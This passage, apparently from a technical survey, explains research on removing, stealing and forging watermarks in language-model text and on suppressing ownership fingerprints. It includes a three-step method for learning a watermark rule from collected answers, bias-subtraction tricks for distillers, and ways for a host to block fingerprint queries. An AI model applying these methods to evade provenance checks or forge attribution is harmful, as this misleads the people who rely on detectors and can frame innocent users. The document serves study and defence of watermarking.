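| Llama 2 7B without special training | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 without special training | 86.1% |
| Llama 2 7B trained on a different watermark | 90.9% to 97.6% |
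| Qwen2.5 7B trained on Aaronson's watermark | 97.3% |

Knowing which watermark the provider used made little difference. Most of the improvement came from practising against some watermark, probably because all four schemes put their signal in individual tokens. A provider would therefore gain little protection from keeping its algorithm secret if that algorithm resembled the published ones.

In one of their examples, a passage with a green-list watermark had 163 green and 36 red tokens, or 82% green. Rewriting by an untrained Llama 2 7B reduced this to 64%, and rewriting by the trained version reduced it to 51%, about what chance would give if half the vocabulary is green.

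The quality ratings in these tests came from a small language model, and Diaa and colleagues call them imperfect and noisy. They did not test source code or question answering, where a paraphraser has less freedom. They also did not test a defender who retrains or redesigns the watermark in response.

### Counting only usable rewrites

An attacker can remove any watermark by replacing the text with nonsense, so a removal rate means little without a measure of text quality. In April 2026, Li and colleagues combined the two measures in a benchmark of 26,096 attacked texts. The texts came from three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Each text carried one of six watermarks: three that change the logits (the green-list scheme, Unigram and SIR), two that change the probabilities after the softmax (UW and DIP), and an open-source implementation of SynthID-Text.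 The detectors' target false positive rate was 1%.

The researchers report two figures for each attack. Raw removal is the share of initially flagged texts that the detector no longer flags after the attack. The stricter figure counts a text only if it also scores at least 3 out of 5 from Prometheus, a language model built to grade other models' writing. The averages below are for C4, a large collection of web text.

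| Attack | Method | Raw removal | Removal with acceptable quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRA | Rewrites only the spans that a helper model finds suspicious | 90% | 51% |
| LLMP | Asks an ordinary language model to reword the whole text | 87% | 69% |
| SA | Edits token by token, using the watermarked model's own token scores | 85% | 29% |
| DIPPER | Runs the text through a dedicated paraphrasing model | 82% | 59% |
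| RW | Zhang and colleagues' random walk | 79% | 36% |

The order changes because an attack can damage the text while removing the mark. On SynthID-Text with the Meta and Alibaba models, SA removed 186 of 191 marks, but only 49 of the resulting texts passed the quality test. Ordinary rewording removed 178 of 192, and 170 of the resulting texts passed. A model that rewords a whole passage can keep its sentences consistent with one another, which is presumably harder for an attack that changes one token or span at a time. Rewording was therefore the most effective of the five attacks, and it also needs the least expertise. The random walk, which underlies the most general theorem about watermark removal, was among the weakest.

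When Li and colleagues raised the quality threshold from 3 to 4 on web text from the Meta and Alibaba models, the lead of the rewording attack LLMP over the next-best attack grew for every watermark. The lead was smaller for some individual models. Under the original threshold, SIRA averaged 71% on text from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, compared with 74% for LLMP, but only about 40% on text from the other two models.

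The last two columns of the table use different denominators. Raw removal counts only texts that the detector initially flagged, while the quality-adjusted figure counts all texts, so it also falls if the watermark was hard to detect before the attack. On Dolly, a collection of instructions and questions, the SynthID-Text detector initially flagged only 113 of 200 marked texts from the Meta and Alibaba models. Rewording removed the mark from 112 of those, with acceptable quality in 104, but the adjusted success rate was only 52% because it was calculated over all 200 texts. The extreme case was SIR on the same collection, where the detector flagged almost none of the marked texts. Every attack therefore scored zero, even though the watermark had not resisted removal.

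For the same reason, the adjusted figures are a poor guide to which watermark is hardest to remove. The raw removal rates are somewhat better. Rewording removed 79% of the green-list marks on web text, 89% of the SynthID-Text marks and 95% of the UW marks. The differences are real but modest, and the tests used short passages from small models. No people graded the rewritten texts, so the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable depends on Prometheus's grades.

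### Averaging several models

An attacker can also avoid the mark while generating the text. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks*, average the next-token probabilities of several models and draw each token from the average. Each provider's watermark shifts the probabilities in a direction set by its own secret key, and because the keys are unrelated, the shifts partly cancel.

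In the running example, suppose three models would give roughly the same probabilities without watermarks, and each uses its own green list covering half the vocabulary. Only the first provider's model favours that provider's green tokens, while the other two have no average bias towards or against them. The first provider's surplus in a 200-token passage falls from 40 to about 13, and z falls from 5.7 to 1.9. Its detector would need about 900 tokens to reach a z of 4.

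Wu and colleagues prove that, as the number of models grows, the average approaches the distribution the models would share without watermarks, apart from a small error. The proof assumes that the watermarks are independent and that none systematically favours particular words. In practice, the models split text into tokens differently, so the method sometimes lets one model finish a word alone. This affected only about 3% of tokens on medical and legal questions.

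In tests of six watermarks on three open models, averaging three models brought the z-score below 2 in 17 of 18 combinations. The exception was Aaronson's watermark on Llama 3.1 8B, at 3.7. Averaging five models brought every score below 2.3. These scores come from a test on the generation process. Detectors applied to the finished text were more successful. With five models and a false positive rate of 5%, they still flagged 43% of texts with Aaronson's watermark and 39% of those with the green-list watermark, down from 96% and 93%.

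The text often improved. For example, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 51% with a watermark to 70% when averaged with other models. Much of that gain probably came from the other models, since one of them, Ministral 3 8B, scored 84% alone without a watermark.

The averaging attack needs each model's probabilities, whereas a rewriting attack works on any text that someone can copy. An attacker who has the weights can leave out the watermarking code, so averaging matters mainly for services that add a watermark and also return detailed probabilities.

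Providers could resist averaging by coordinating their watermarks. When Wu and colleagues made three models favour the same tokens, every watermark's z-score stayed above 4 after averaging, and Aaronson's was 25. But competing companies would have to share the secret that determines the signal, and a leak at one company would expose every company's watermark. Coordination would not help against paraphrasing by an unwatermarked model.

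### What defenders can still detect

According to Zhang and colleagues, early tests in 2023 by Kirchenbauer's group and others found that paraphrasing had mixed success against the sturdier watermarks, because it often left strings of the original text intact or made the writing worse. This fits the arithmetic at the start of this section, where a watermark can be detected in a long enough text if a fixed share of the marked tokens survives.

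Better paraphrasers leave less evidence of a watermark to accumulate as the text gets longer. Diaa and colleagues tracked this evidence for a green-list watermark using the p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score as high by chance. At around 500 tokens, the typical p-value was 0.10 after an untrained Llama 2 7B had paraphrased the text and 0.4 after the trained one had. The 0.10 might eventually fall to a significant level in a much longer document, but 0.4 is close to the 0.5 typical of unmarked text. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that between 400 and 800 tokens, the z-score of marked text kept rising while that of attacked text levelled off.

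Some watermarks still survive rewriting in newer tests. In the tests by Li and colleagues, ordinary rewording left about 13% of the initially detected web texts detectable on average, and 33% for the green-list scheme on Meta's model. DIPPER left 45% of SIR watermarks detectable on Mistral's model. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, a random walk similar to Zhang and colleagues' left between 24% and 57% of texts detectable at a 5% false positive rate, and lowered the quality of the writing.

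Rates like these are of little use to a teacher with one suspicious essay, who can learn almost nothing from a negative result if the student may have paraphrased the text. They are more useful to a platform investigating a thousand posts from one network of accounts. If none of the posts were watermarked, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 10 by chance. If all of them were watermarked and ordinary rewording left the mark detectable in 13%, it would flag about 130. Even a trained paraphraser with a 96.6% evasion rate would leave about 34, which is too many to be a coincidence if the posts are independent. The platform could conclude that much of the network's text came from the watermarked model, but it could not say with confidence which posts did.

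## Learning a fixed watermark rule and forging it

A paraphraser can remove a watermark without knowing anything about the key. Forging one is harder because the forger has to pick words that match a secret rule. But a provider that keeps one key applies the same rule to every answer, so each answer reveals a little of it. An attacker who collects enough answers can work out much of the rule without learning the key.

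### Why a constant key leaks

Suppose an unmarked model follows "very" with "cold" 10% of the time. The provider then adds a green-list watermark that depends on the preceding word, with half the vocabulary green and a bonus δ of 2. If many other words would fit, "cold" will now follow "very" about 18% of the time if it is green there, and about 2% if it is red. A single answer may contain "very" only once, so an attacker can learn almost nothing from it. After 100 occurrences, the attacker would expect to see "cold" about 18 times if it is green and about twice if it is red, a difference that is easy to detect.

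If the provider used a new key for every answer, "cold" would be green half the time and its average frequency would return to 10%. Distortion-free watermarks also leak, because a single key always favours the same words in the same context.

### A $42 attack

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated this comparison. Their attacker knows the watermarking algorithm but not the key, and has no access to the detector. The attack has three steps:

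1. The attacker sends thousands of prompts to the marked model and the same prompts to an ordinary open model.
2. For each token and context, the attacker divides the token's frequency in the marked answers by its frequency in the unmarked ones. A ratio of 2 or more gets a score of 1, a ratio below 1 gets 0, and the 1.76 that "cold" would have in the example gets 0.88.
3. To forge the mark, the attacker generates text with the open model and raises each token's logit in proportion to its score. To remove the mark, the attacker lowers the logits instead while paraphrasing.

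The main target was a version of the more elaborate rule described earlier. It looks back over three tokens but uses at most one of them, together with the candidate token. The attacker collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens, far too few to cover most three-token contexts even once. But because at most one preceding token matters, the attacker could count pairs of tokens, which recur far more often than sequences of four. Without counting pairs, the attacker's success rate at forging the watermark fell from around 80% to below 50%.

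The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at OpenAI's January 2024 prices, and about 10,000 worked nearly as well. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes a newer attack that also uses 10,000 watermarked texts. After paying for the queries once, the attacker can forge as many texts as they like.

Jovanović and colleagues set the detector's false positive rate at 1 in 1,000 and counted a forgery as successful only if GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10. With Mistral 7B as the attacker's model, 80% to 86% of forgeries succeeded. The attacker could also paraphrase an unmarked text so that it carried the watermark, and this succeeded at least 74% of the time.

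The stolen rule also helped attackers remove the watermark from long texts. On answers averaging more than 1,000 tokens, the DIPPER paraphraser removed the watermark in 0% to 3% of cases by itself and in 76% to 90% with the stolen scores. Asking ChatGPT to paraphrase removed it in 16% to 20% of cases.

### Mixed results in later tests

Li and colleagues tested two forgers and five rule-based removal attacks on the green-list scheme, using Llama 3.1 8B. They tried four configurations, combining a context of one or three tokens with a green fraction of a quarter or a half.

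The better forger, DE-MARK, sends chosen prompts to the marked model and uses the model's token scores to infer which tokens the watermark favours. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of its forgeries but recognised only 56% to 80% of genuine marked texts in the same runs, because a provider has to keep the watermark's bias small to protect the quality of its text and a forger doesn't. When Li and colleagues also required forgeries to have a quality score of at least 3 out of 5, the success rate fell to between 47% and 64%. DE-MARK took more than 11 hours to produce each batch of 100 forgeries, not counting some of the preparation.

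Jovanović and colleagues built the other forger. It worked more than 80% of the time in most of their own tests, but in Li and colleagues' tests the detector accepted only 0% to 1% of its output, and none of the output was of acceptable quality. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Context length may explain part of it, because in a later test on another watermark, the same method forged most texts with a context of two tokens but at most 3% with a context of three. But context length can't explain the failures with a context of one token, which should be the easiest to learn. The cause could also be that the two groups used different models and prompts, or that Li and colleagues adapted the original code to their own system. Each of their runs also had only 100 texts. The attack can work, but its success rate in one setting is a poor guide to its success rate in another.

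Knowing the rule seldom helped attackers remove the watermark. The table shows how often each method removed it while keeping the text's quality acceptable, alongside the same rate for the best general rewriting attack, which was DIPPER in every case.

| Removal method | Range over the four configurations | Beat DIPPER (59% to 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| B4 | 60% to 83% | 2 of 4 |
| Jovanović and colleagues' method | 41% to 53% | 0 of 4 |
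| MIP | 10% to 55% | 0 of 4 |
| SCTS | 20% to 46% | 0 of 4 |
| DE-MARK | 0% to 42% | 0 of 4 |

B4 led by 13 percentage points in one configuration and by 3 in another. It trains a model to imitate the marked model's outputs instead of compiling a list of favoured tokens. Jovanović and colleagues' method removed 75% to 88% of marks before the quality test, so its weakness was the quality of its writing. SCTS produced texts that read well but often kept the mark, and it needed about 40 hours or more per 100 texts.

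Ordinary paraphrasing already works well on short passages like these. A stolen rule is therefore most useful to someone who wants to remove the watermark from a long document or forge a watermark, which paraphrasing cannot do.

### Why forgery matters

A forger can make harmful text appear to come from a provider whose model would refuse to write it. In one of Jovanović and colleagues' tests, the watermarked model was a 13-billion-parameter Llama that refused every harmful request. The attacker learned the watermark from Llama's harmless answers, then used a less cautious model to answer the harmful requests with the forged watermark. The detector attributed 87% of the resulting texts to Llama, counting only those of good quality.

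Forgery can hurt individuals too. A classmate could paraphrase a student's essay so that it carries a stolen watermark, then report it as machine-written. Some watermarks encode a customer's identity, and a forger could use one to incriminate that customer.

A low false positive rate doesn't protect against forgery, because it covers only accidental matches and a forger matches the green list on purpose. Once forgery is practical, a positive result shows only that the text came from the model or from someone who wanted it to look as if it had. A provider could then disown its model's own output by calling it a forgery.

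### Robustness, multiple keys and open detectors

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that common ways of strengthening a watermark create new openings for attackers.

A robust watermark survives small edits, including edits that change the meaning. An attacker can therefore get one answer from the model, alter a few words and present the result as the model's own. Pang and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing. In their example, a watermarked biography of Alan Turing kept its z-score of 5.98 after they changed his dates, nationality and other details. When they had GPT-4 make such changes, 94% of the altered texts still scored above the detection threshold of 4. They checked 100 by hand, and 92 were fluent but now false or opposite in meaning.

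The watermark also survives larger insertions. Suppose an attacker scatters 40 offensive words through a 200-token passage with 140 green tokens. If each green list depends on the preceding token, every insertion adds one random result and makes the next token's result random too. The expected total is then 152 green tokens out of 240, which gives a z of about 4.1, still just above the threshold. Pang and colleagues found that attackers could typically add toxic words amounting to more than 20% of the original length.

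This attack needs one query and no knowledge of the rule, so hiding the key better would not stop it. Pang and colleagues suggest adding a digital signature, which becomes invalid if anyone changes a single character. That would expose an altered biography, but only to readers who expect a signature. Anyone who wants to hide a text's origin can also invalidate the signature by changing one character.

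Using several keys makes the rule harder to learn but the watermark easier to avoid. If the provider picks a key at random for each request, an attacker can ask for the next word of the same text several times. Each key favours different words, so the biases tend to cancel across the answers, as they do when an attacker averages several companies' models. In the Turing example, an attack that exploited multiple keys reduced the z-score to 2.40.

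An open detector lets attackers test their work. If it returns a score, they can try several candidates for each word and keep the one that lowers the score to remove a watermark, or raises it to forge one. Pang and colleagues propose adding noise to the score to hinder forgers. They generate the noise from the submitted text, so the same text always gets the same noise and an attacker cannot average it away by resubmitting the text.

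### Whether detection can be public

The European code of practice calls for providers to supply a detector, so the risk of opening access to one matters in practice. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much each level of access helps an attacker. They used text from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, human-written answers as material for forgery, and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The attacks in this table all rephrase the text.

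| Watermark and attack | No detector | Yes-or-no answer | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel sampling, removal | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Gumbel sampling, forgery | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Green-list scheme, removal | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Green-list scheme, forgery | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |

Someone removing a watermark can use a yes-or-no detector to learn when to stop, which saves some unnecessary rewriting. Such a detector hardly helps a forger, who gets no sign of progress until the text crosses the threshold. Detectors that return a single p-value for the whole text are nearly as risky as those that score each token, because an attacker can add a word and see how much the p-value changes.

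Milis and colleagues also propose splitting the watermark between two keys. The generator picks one of the keys at random for each token. The provider releases a detector for one key, keeps the other key secret, and uses a private detector that combines both. The two keys should give similar scores in untouched text. An attacker guided by the public detector mainly changes the public score, so a large gap between the scores is evidence of tampering.

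This caught many forgeries but not all. When an attacker with token scores replaced up to 20% of the words in human-written text, 99% of the results fooled the public detector, but only 19% also passed both of the provider's private tests. An attacker who knew about the tampering test and stopped before the gap grew too large raised that figure to 45%. Milis and colleagues call the remaining liability "real but bounded", though a bound of nearly half is not very reassuring. Their case is much stronger for a yes-or-no detector, which does not give the scores this attack requires.

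The split has other drawbacks. Each key carries only half the signal, so on the first 100 tokens of an answer the public detector caught 25% of marked texts, compared with 58% for the combined one. A reader who has only the public detector will still believe a forgery until the provider runs the private tests. The tampering test also misses attacks that don't use the detector, such as piggyback edits and forgery with a rule learned from collected answers, because they affect both keys about equally. Several of the researchers work at Meta and helped design TextSeal, the watermark used in most of these tests, so an independent replication would be useful.

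### Changing keys and limiting queries

A provider can respond to theft by changing the key, but it must do so before an attacker collects enough text. One request every ten seconds yields 8,640 answers a day, close to the 10,000 that were enough for Jovanović and colleagues. Monthly changes would be far too slow, and even daily ones might be too slow against a customer with several accounts. After a year of daily changes, the detector would have to test 365 keys, which would raise its false positive rate at a threshold of 4 to more than 1%.

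Changing the key also does not stop an attacker from forging text with a rule learned earlier. The detector still accepts old keys, so January's rule still works in June. The provider could accept each key only for text written while that key was in use, but it would need a reliable date for the text, and a forger can backdate a document.

A provider can make the attacker's counts less informative by choosing among several keys at random for each answer, although Jovanović and colleagues report that forgery still succeeded against a server with multiple keys. Milis and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Aremu and colleagues that uses multiple keys to detect forgeries. A genuine answer should match only one of the provider's keys, while a forgery learned from answers with different keys should match several. This would address forgery, but Pang and colleagues found that multiple keys make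 a watermark easier to remove.

Limits on detector queries hinder forgers more than people trying to remove a mark. Testing five candidates for each word of a 200-token text takes 1,000 queries, so a cap of 100 a day would stretch the forgery over ten days. But in Milis and colleagues' yes-or-no removal attack, the attacker submits one paraphrase at a time, each more heavily reworded than the last, and may need only about five queries. A cap low enough to stop that would also make the detector useless to a school checking a class's essays. Anthropic restricts its detector to selected groups, which keeps it from most attackers but means that a student accused because of a forged mark can't use it to check the accusation.

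## Marks meant to survive in a copied or fine-tuned model

A forger learns a watermark by studying thousands of marked answers, and a student model trained on those answers can learn it by accident. The student then becomes slightly more likely to use the same words as its teacher, which the teacher's owner can look for as evidence of copying. A developer who publishes a model's weights needs different evidence, because anyone who retrains the model already has a legitimate copy. The developer can train a fingerprint into the weights before release and look for it later in suspicious products.

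### How a watermark passes from teacher to student

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call this inheritance radioactivity. In their scenario, Alice sells access to a watermarked model and suspects that Bob trained his own model on its answers. She asks how likely Bob's model would be to choose so many green tokens if it had never learned from her text. In that case each token she scores would be green with probability γ, so the p-value is

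p = P(X ≥ G), where X follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability γ

Here N is the number of tokens Alice scores and G is the number that are green. In the experiments γ was 0.25. Alice would expect 56,250 green tokens by chance among 225,000, with a standard deviation of about 205. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ takes about 876 extra green tokens, which raises the green share only from 25% to 25.4%. This increase is too small to notice in a single answer, but Alice can detect it across all 225,000 tokens.

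Running the ordinary detector on whatever Bob's model writes is a weak test. Each pair of words has its own, unrelated green list, so Bob's model prefers green tokens only after word sequences that appeared in its marked training text. Alice therefore tests the model on those sequences. If she has Bob's weights, she feeds her own marked text through his model and scores the token it predicts at each position. If she has only API access, she prompts his model with instructions like the ones he probably used, and scores only the tokens that follow sequences common in her marked text.

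This creates a risk of false alarms, because Bob's model may repeat green words from Alice's marked prompts. Even when Sander and colleagues counted each combination of words only once, models in the API test that had not been trained on marked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, so an innocent developer would have faced seemingly overwhelming evidence. When they also skipped sequences that had already appeared in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

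### The marked share and the owner's access

Sander and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark that used the two preceding tokens. They then trained Llama 1 7B on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked pairs.

| What Alice has | Marked share of Bob's training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's weights and a record of the text he collected | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
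| API access and a record of the text he collected | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Bob's weights only | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Bob's weights only | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| API access only | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The last row is the most realistic for a commercial rival, which would keep its weights private and could collect answers through other people's accounts. The test takes roughly 10,000 queries, which cost little. Even a poor record helps, though. When Alice had Bob's weights and the marked share was 5%, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ even though Bob had trained on only 0.1% of the text in her records.

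Without a watermark, Alice would have to test whether Bob's model had memorised particular texts. Sander and colleagues found that this worked only if she both had the model's weights and knew precisely what data he had trained it on.

The trace is stronger if Bob uses a higher learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. A tenfold increase lowered the typical p-value from 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Training the student again on human-written text weakened the trace, raising the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence.

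### Why a longer context leaves less trace

Like a forger, a student model learns the watermark from repetition, so it has more trouble when the watermark depends on more preceding tokens. Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on marked text and scored 30,000 tokens from each, obtained through an API. The typical p-value was 10⁻⁴⁴ when the green list depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Aaronson's watermark followed the same pattern, with a p-value of about 0.002 at four tokens.

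Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found a steeper decline for SynthID-Text. They trained Llama 7B on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from GLM-4-9B-chat and tested the student's output a million tokens at a time. The watermark was unmistakable when it used one preceding token, but when it used two, the result was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.58).

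Google's published experiments with SynthID-Text used a context of four tokens. Pan and colleagues scored everything the student model wrote, and Sander and colleagues' more selective test might find more traces of the watermark. But a watermark with a context long enough to resist theft may still reveal little about who trained on the marked answers. A provider that wants to catch distillers would need a shorter context, which would make the watermark easier to forge.

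### Rewriting the data or cancelling the bias

Pan and colleagues also studied copiers who know that the teacher's answers may carry a watermark. Such a copier can paraphrase the answers before training on them. A more careful copier first works out which tokens the watermark favours and steers the paraphraser away from them.

The copier can also leave the training data unchanged and counteract the watermark after training the student. To find the watermark, the copier compares the student's predictions before and after training, averaged over many passages that end in the same word. The averaging mostly cancels what the student learned about subjects such as history or chemistry, which depends on the whole passage, but keeps the watermark's preference, which depends only on the last word or two. The copier then subtracts that preference from the student's logits whenever the student answers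 a question.

The table shows the results for a green-list watermark that used one preceding token. MT-Bench is a test of conversation and reasoning, scored out of 10. The student scored 2.64 on it before training.

| What the copier does | p-value over 30,000 tokens | Student's MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 |
| Paraphrases the data | 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Paraphrases the data and avoids favoured tokens | 0.74 | 2.94 |
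| Subtracts the bias from the student's logits | 0.012 | 4.02 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the last two methods thoroughly eliminate the watermark, but their own figures suggest that subtraction leaves a faint trace. The p-value fell from 0.10 at 10,000 tokens to 0.03 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000, almost exactly as it would with a weak but steady signal. If the trend continued, the p-value would reach 10⁻⁵ at about 110,000 tokens, far fewer than the 600,000 that Sander and colleagues scored in their API test. Subtraction also hides the watermark only while the copier controls the software that runs the student. The weights still contain the bias, so a copier who published them would let the owner run a much better test.

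Targeted paraphrasing leaves no such trend, since its p-value stayed near 0.7 at every length. But the student improved only about a fifth as much as it would have with the original answers. Some of that loss may come from DIPPER, the paraphrasing model Pan and colleagues used. Ordinary language models preserved quality better in Li and colleagues' tests of watermark removal, so a copier today might lose less. Paraphrasing also took 37 hours on eight data-centre GPUs, including the search for favoured tokens, while subtraction needed under four hours of preparation.

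A copier who trains on outputs from several providers can unintentionally weaken each provider's watermark. When half the training data carried a green-list watermark and the other half SynthID-Text, the p-value over 10,000 tokens rose from 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸ for the green-list watermark and from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. Adding more teachers with different keys made each watermark harder to detect, while the student's performance stayed about the same. An owner could still detect the copying, but would have to score more tokens than if the rival had copied a single model.

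### Services that return scores or embeddings

Some valuable outputs, such as numerical scores, contain too few words to hold a text watermark. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied the ability of models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade other models' answers. Their method collects numerical scores and converts them into comparisons and rankings to train a student model. The best student reached 87% accuracy at picking the better of two answers.

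For ordinary text, Sun and colleagues describe ModelShield, a method designed to catch distillers. The provider gives the model a standing instruction to work certain words into its answers, and later tests whether a suspected student overuses them. Sun and colleagues also describe LoRD, a way of training students that uses the teacher's answer as a guide to what a good answer looks like instead of as text to reproduce. This makes the student less likely to pick up the teacher's wording and any mark in it.

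Sun and colleagues report that their attack remains effective against ownership tracing, the family of defences that includes ModelShield. However, copying the model accurately defeats such a defence only if the owner's test fails to detect the copy.

Other services sell embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Customers use them for tasks such as search and classification, and a copier can train a rival model to produce the same numbers. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (Shetty, 2025) examines two watermarks, EmbMarker and WARDEN, that alter the embedding when the customer's text contains words from a secret list. In most of the paper's tests, a copier could evade them by submitting paraphrases of each text and averaging the resulting embeddings, because many of the paraphrases no longer contained the secret words.

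Shetty's replacement, WET, mixes the numbers in every embedding according to a secret matrix. The owner checks a suspected copy by reversing the mixing and comparing the result with the original embeddings. WET doesn't rely on secret words that a paraphrase could remove, and Shetty reports near-perfect identification after paraphrasing. The matrix never changes, though, so a copier who estimated it could presumably undo the mark.

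### Training a secret question and answer into the weights

None of these output marks helps a developer whose licensee starts from the published weights. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, instead train the model to give a particular answer to secret prompts, or triggers. Before release, the publisher does the following:

1. It writes ten triggers. Each contains a random-looking string, made from sources such as classical Chinese and the Japanese names of Pokémon, and an instruction that presents the string as a fingerprint message.
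2. It assigns them all the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog.
3. It adds 50 ordinary instructions and answers, so that the model doesn't start producing nonsense.
4. It fine-tunes the model on these 60 examples. This takes less than a minute for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one data-centre GPU.

To check a suspicious product, the publisher needs only API access to submit the triggers and count how often the expected answer comes back. Xu and colleagues claim ownership only if every trigger works, although a publisher could set a lower threshold.

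They also offer a sturdier version for when the publisher can get the suspect's weights. The fingerprint is stored in the model's token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, and in a small extra module that the publisher keeps secret. To test a suspect, the publisher combines the suspect's embeddings with the secret module and the rest of the original model, then tries the triggers. Later changes to other parts of the suspect's model therefore don't affect the test.

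An unrelated model has practically no chance of answering a random string with "hedgehog", so a dishonest accuser is a bigger worry than coincidence. A company could search for a strange prompt that happens to draw a strange answer from a rival's model, then present the pair as its own fingerprint. An honest publisher therefore needs to show that it chose the pairs before releasing the model, and Xu and colleagues accept that this may require a trusted third party. Another scheme, Chain-and-Hash, selects the answers with a cryptographic calculation, which leaves an accuser less freedom to invent a pair afterwards.

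Xu and colleagues show that a second developer can add a fingerprint to a model that already has one, and they present this as a way to record everyone's contribution. But a thief can add a fingerprint to a stolen model in the same way. If two companies each produce a working trigger, only a dated record can show who came first.

### Fine-tuning, quantisation and merging

Xu and colleagues fingerprinted 11 models and fine-tuned them into 51 derivatives, using between 45,000 and 219,000 training examples. The version that relies on the secret module survived every time. With the basic API version, only 32% to 44% of triggers still worked on ten of the models. When Xu and colleagues wrote the triggers as a dialogue and trained the model only on the answer, every trigger survived in 11 of 12 new tests, and 75% survived in the other.

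*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports much worse results for instructional fingerprints on newer models. After fine-tuning on the WildChatFr conversation data, the triggers never worked on Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen2.5 3B, and worked 40% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. The two sets of tests used different models and data, so it is unclear which difference mattered. But a publisher cannot know what data a licensee will use, and these results make survival through fine-tuning look much less certain than Xu and colleagues' figures suggest.

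As an alternative, the same paper proposes training the model to watermark its own answers to a chosen kind of prompt. This watermark survived in all three models. It spreads the evidence across many words in many answers, which may be why fine-tuning doesn't remove it as easily as it removes a single memorised reply.

Licensees also change models without training them. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and pruning removes some weights. Modest quantisation usually changes predictions only slightly, so a firmly memorised answer should often survive. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* tested both changes, as well as fine-tuning and several settings, and found that only its own fingerprint survived every test.

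Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. It threatens a fingerprint more directly, because the other model never learned the trigger and its weights dilute the link between the trigger and its response. MergePrint searches for triggers that keep working after a merge, but the search produces unnatural strings of characters that a hostile host can easily recognise as triggers.

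### Deliberate suppression

A licensee may make any of these changes for innocent reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests ten fingerprinting schemes against a host trying to hide a model's origin. The host has the weights, controls the software that answers customers, and knows how the fingerprinting works but not the secret triggers. The host has no equally good model to rewrite the answers, since anyone who had one would have little reason to steal.

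| How the fingerprint works | Schemes tested | Highest share of fingerprint queries suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorises set answers | 6 | 94% to 100% |
| The owner searches for unnatural prompts with distinctive answers | 3 | 100% |
| The model watermarks its answers on one subject | 1 | 65% |

Memorised answers can be detected because the model gives them far higher probability than almost anything else it writes. The host's software can check for unusually high probabilities in the first few words of an answer and avoid the suspicious token. It leaves other tokens alone, so customers notice little. For the instructional fingerprint, Nasery and colleagues suppressed every memorised answer, and the model's performance on four standard benchmarks fell by less than 5%.

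A publisher could train the fingerprint more lightly so that the model assigns it a lower probability, but Nasery and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning then erases it more easily. A memorised fingerprint has to survive retraining without being easy to detect, and none of the six schemes achieved both.

Unnatural prompts are also easy to detect. A small language model can measure how improbable a text is, and these prompts are far less probable than real customers' questions. A host that refuses to answer them blocks the owner's test with almost no effect on other users.

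The suppression rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because they depend on how the owner checks for fingerprints. One scheme teaches the model facts about invented novels. When the owner asked each question in four wordings and accepted one correct answer, the attack suppressed about 95% of the fingerprints on a Qwen model but only about 70% on a Llama model. With another scheme, Chain-and-Hash, the attack suppressed 95% of 128 fingerprints when the owner accepted the right word anywhere in the reply. About six fingerprints survived. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each fingerprint, the chance of six or more matches would be about 5 in a billion. An owner who calculates these odds could therefore still establish ownership, even though a test requiring every fingerprint to match would fail.

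The subject-specific watermark did best. Nasery and colleagues attacked an earlier form of the fingerprint proposed in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, on a small Llama model trained to watermark its answers about health. The watermark also appeared in about 35% of the texts they generated from prompts unrelated to health, which helped the host learn which words it favoured. Suppressing those words reduced performance by 8% and raised the typical p-value of an answer from 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05. An owner could combine many answers to get stronger evidence, but the host might then notice the run of health questions and block them.

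### Fingerprints from a model's natural properties

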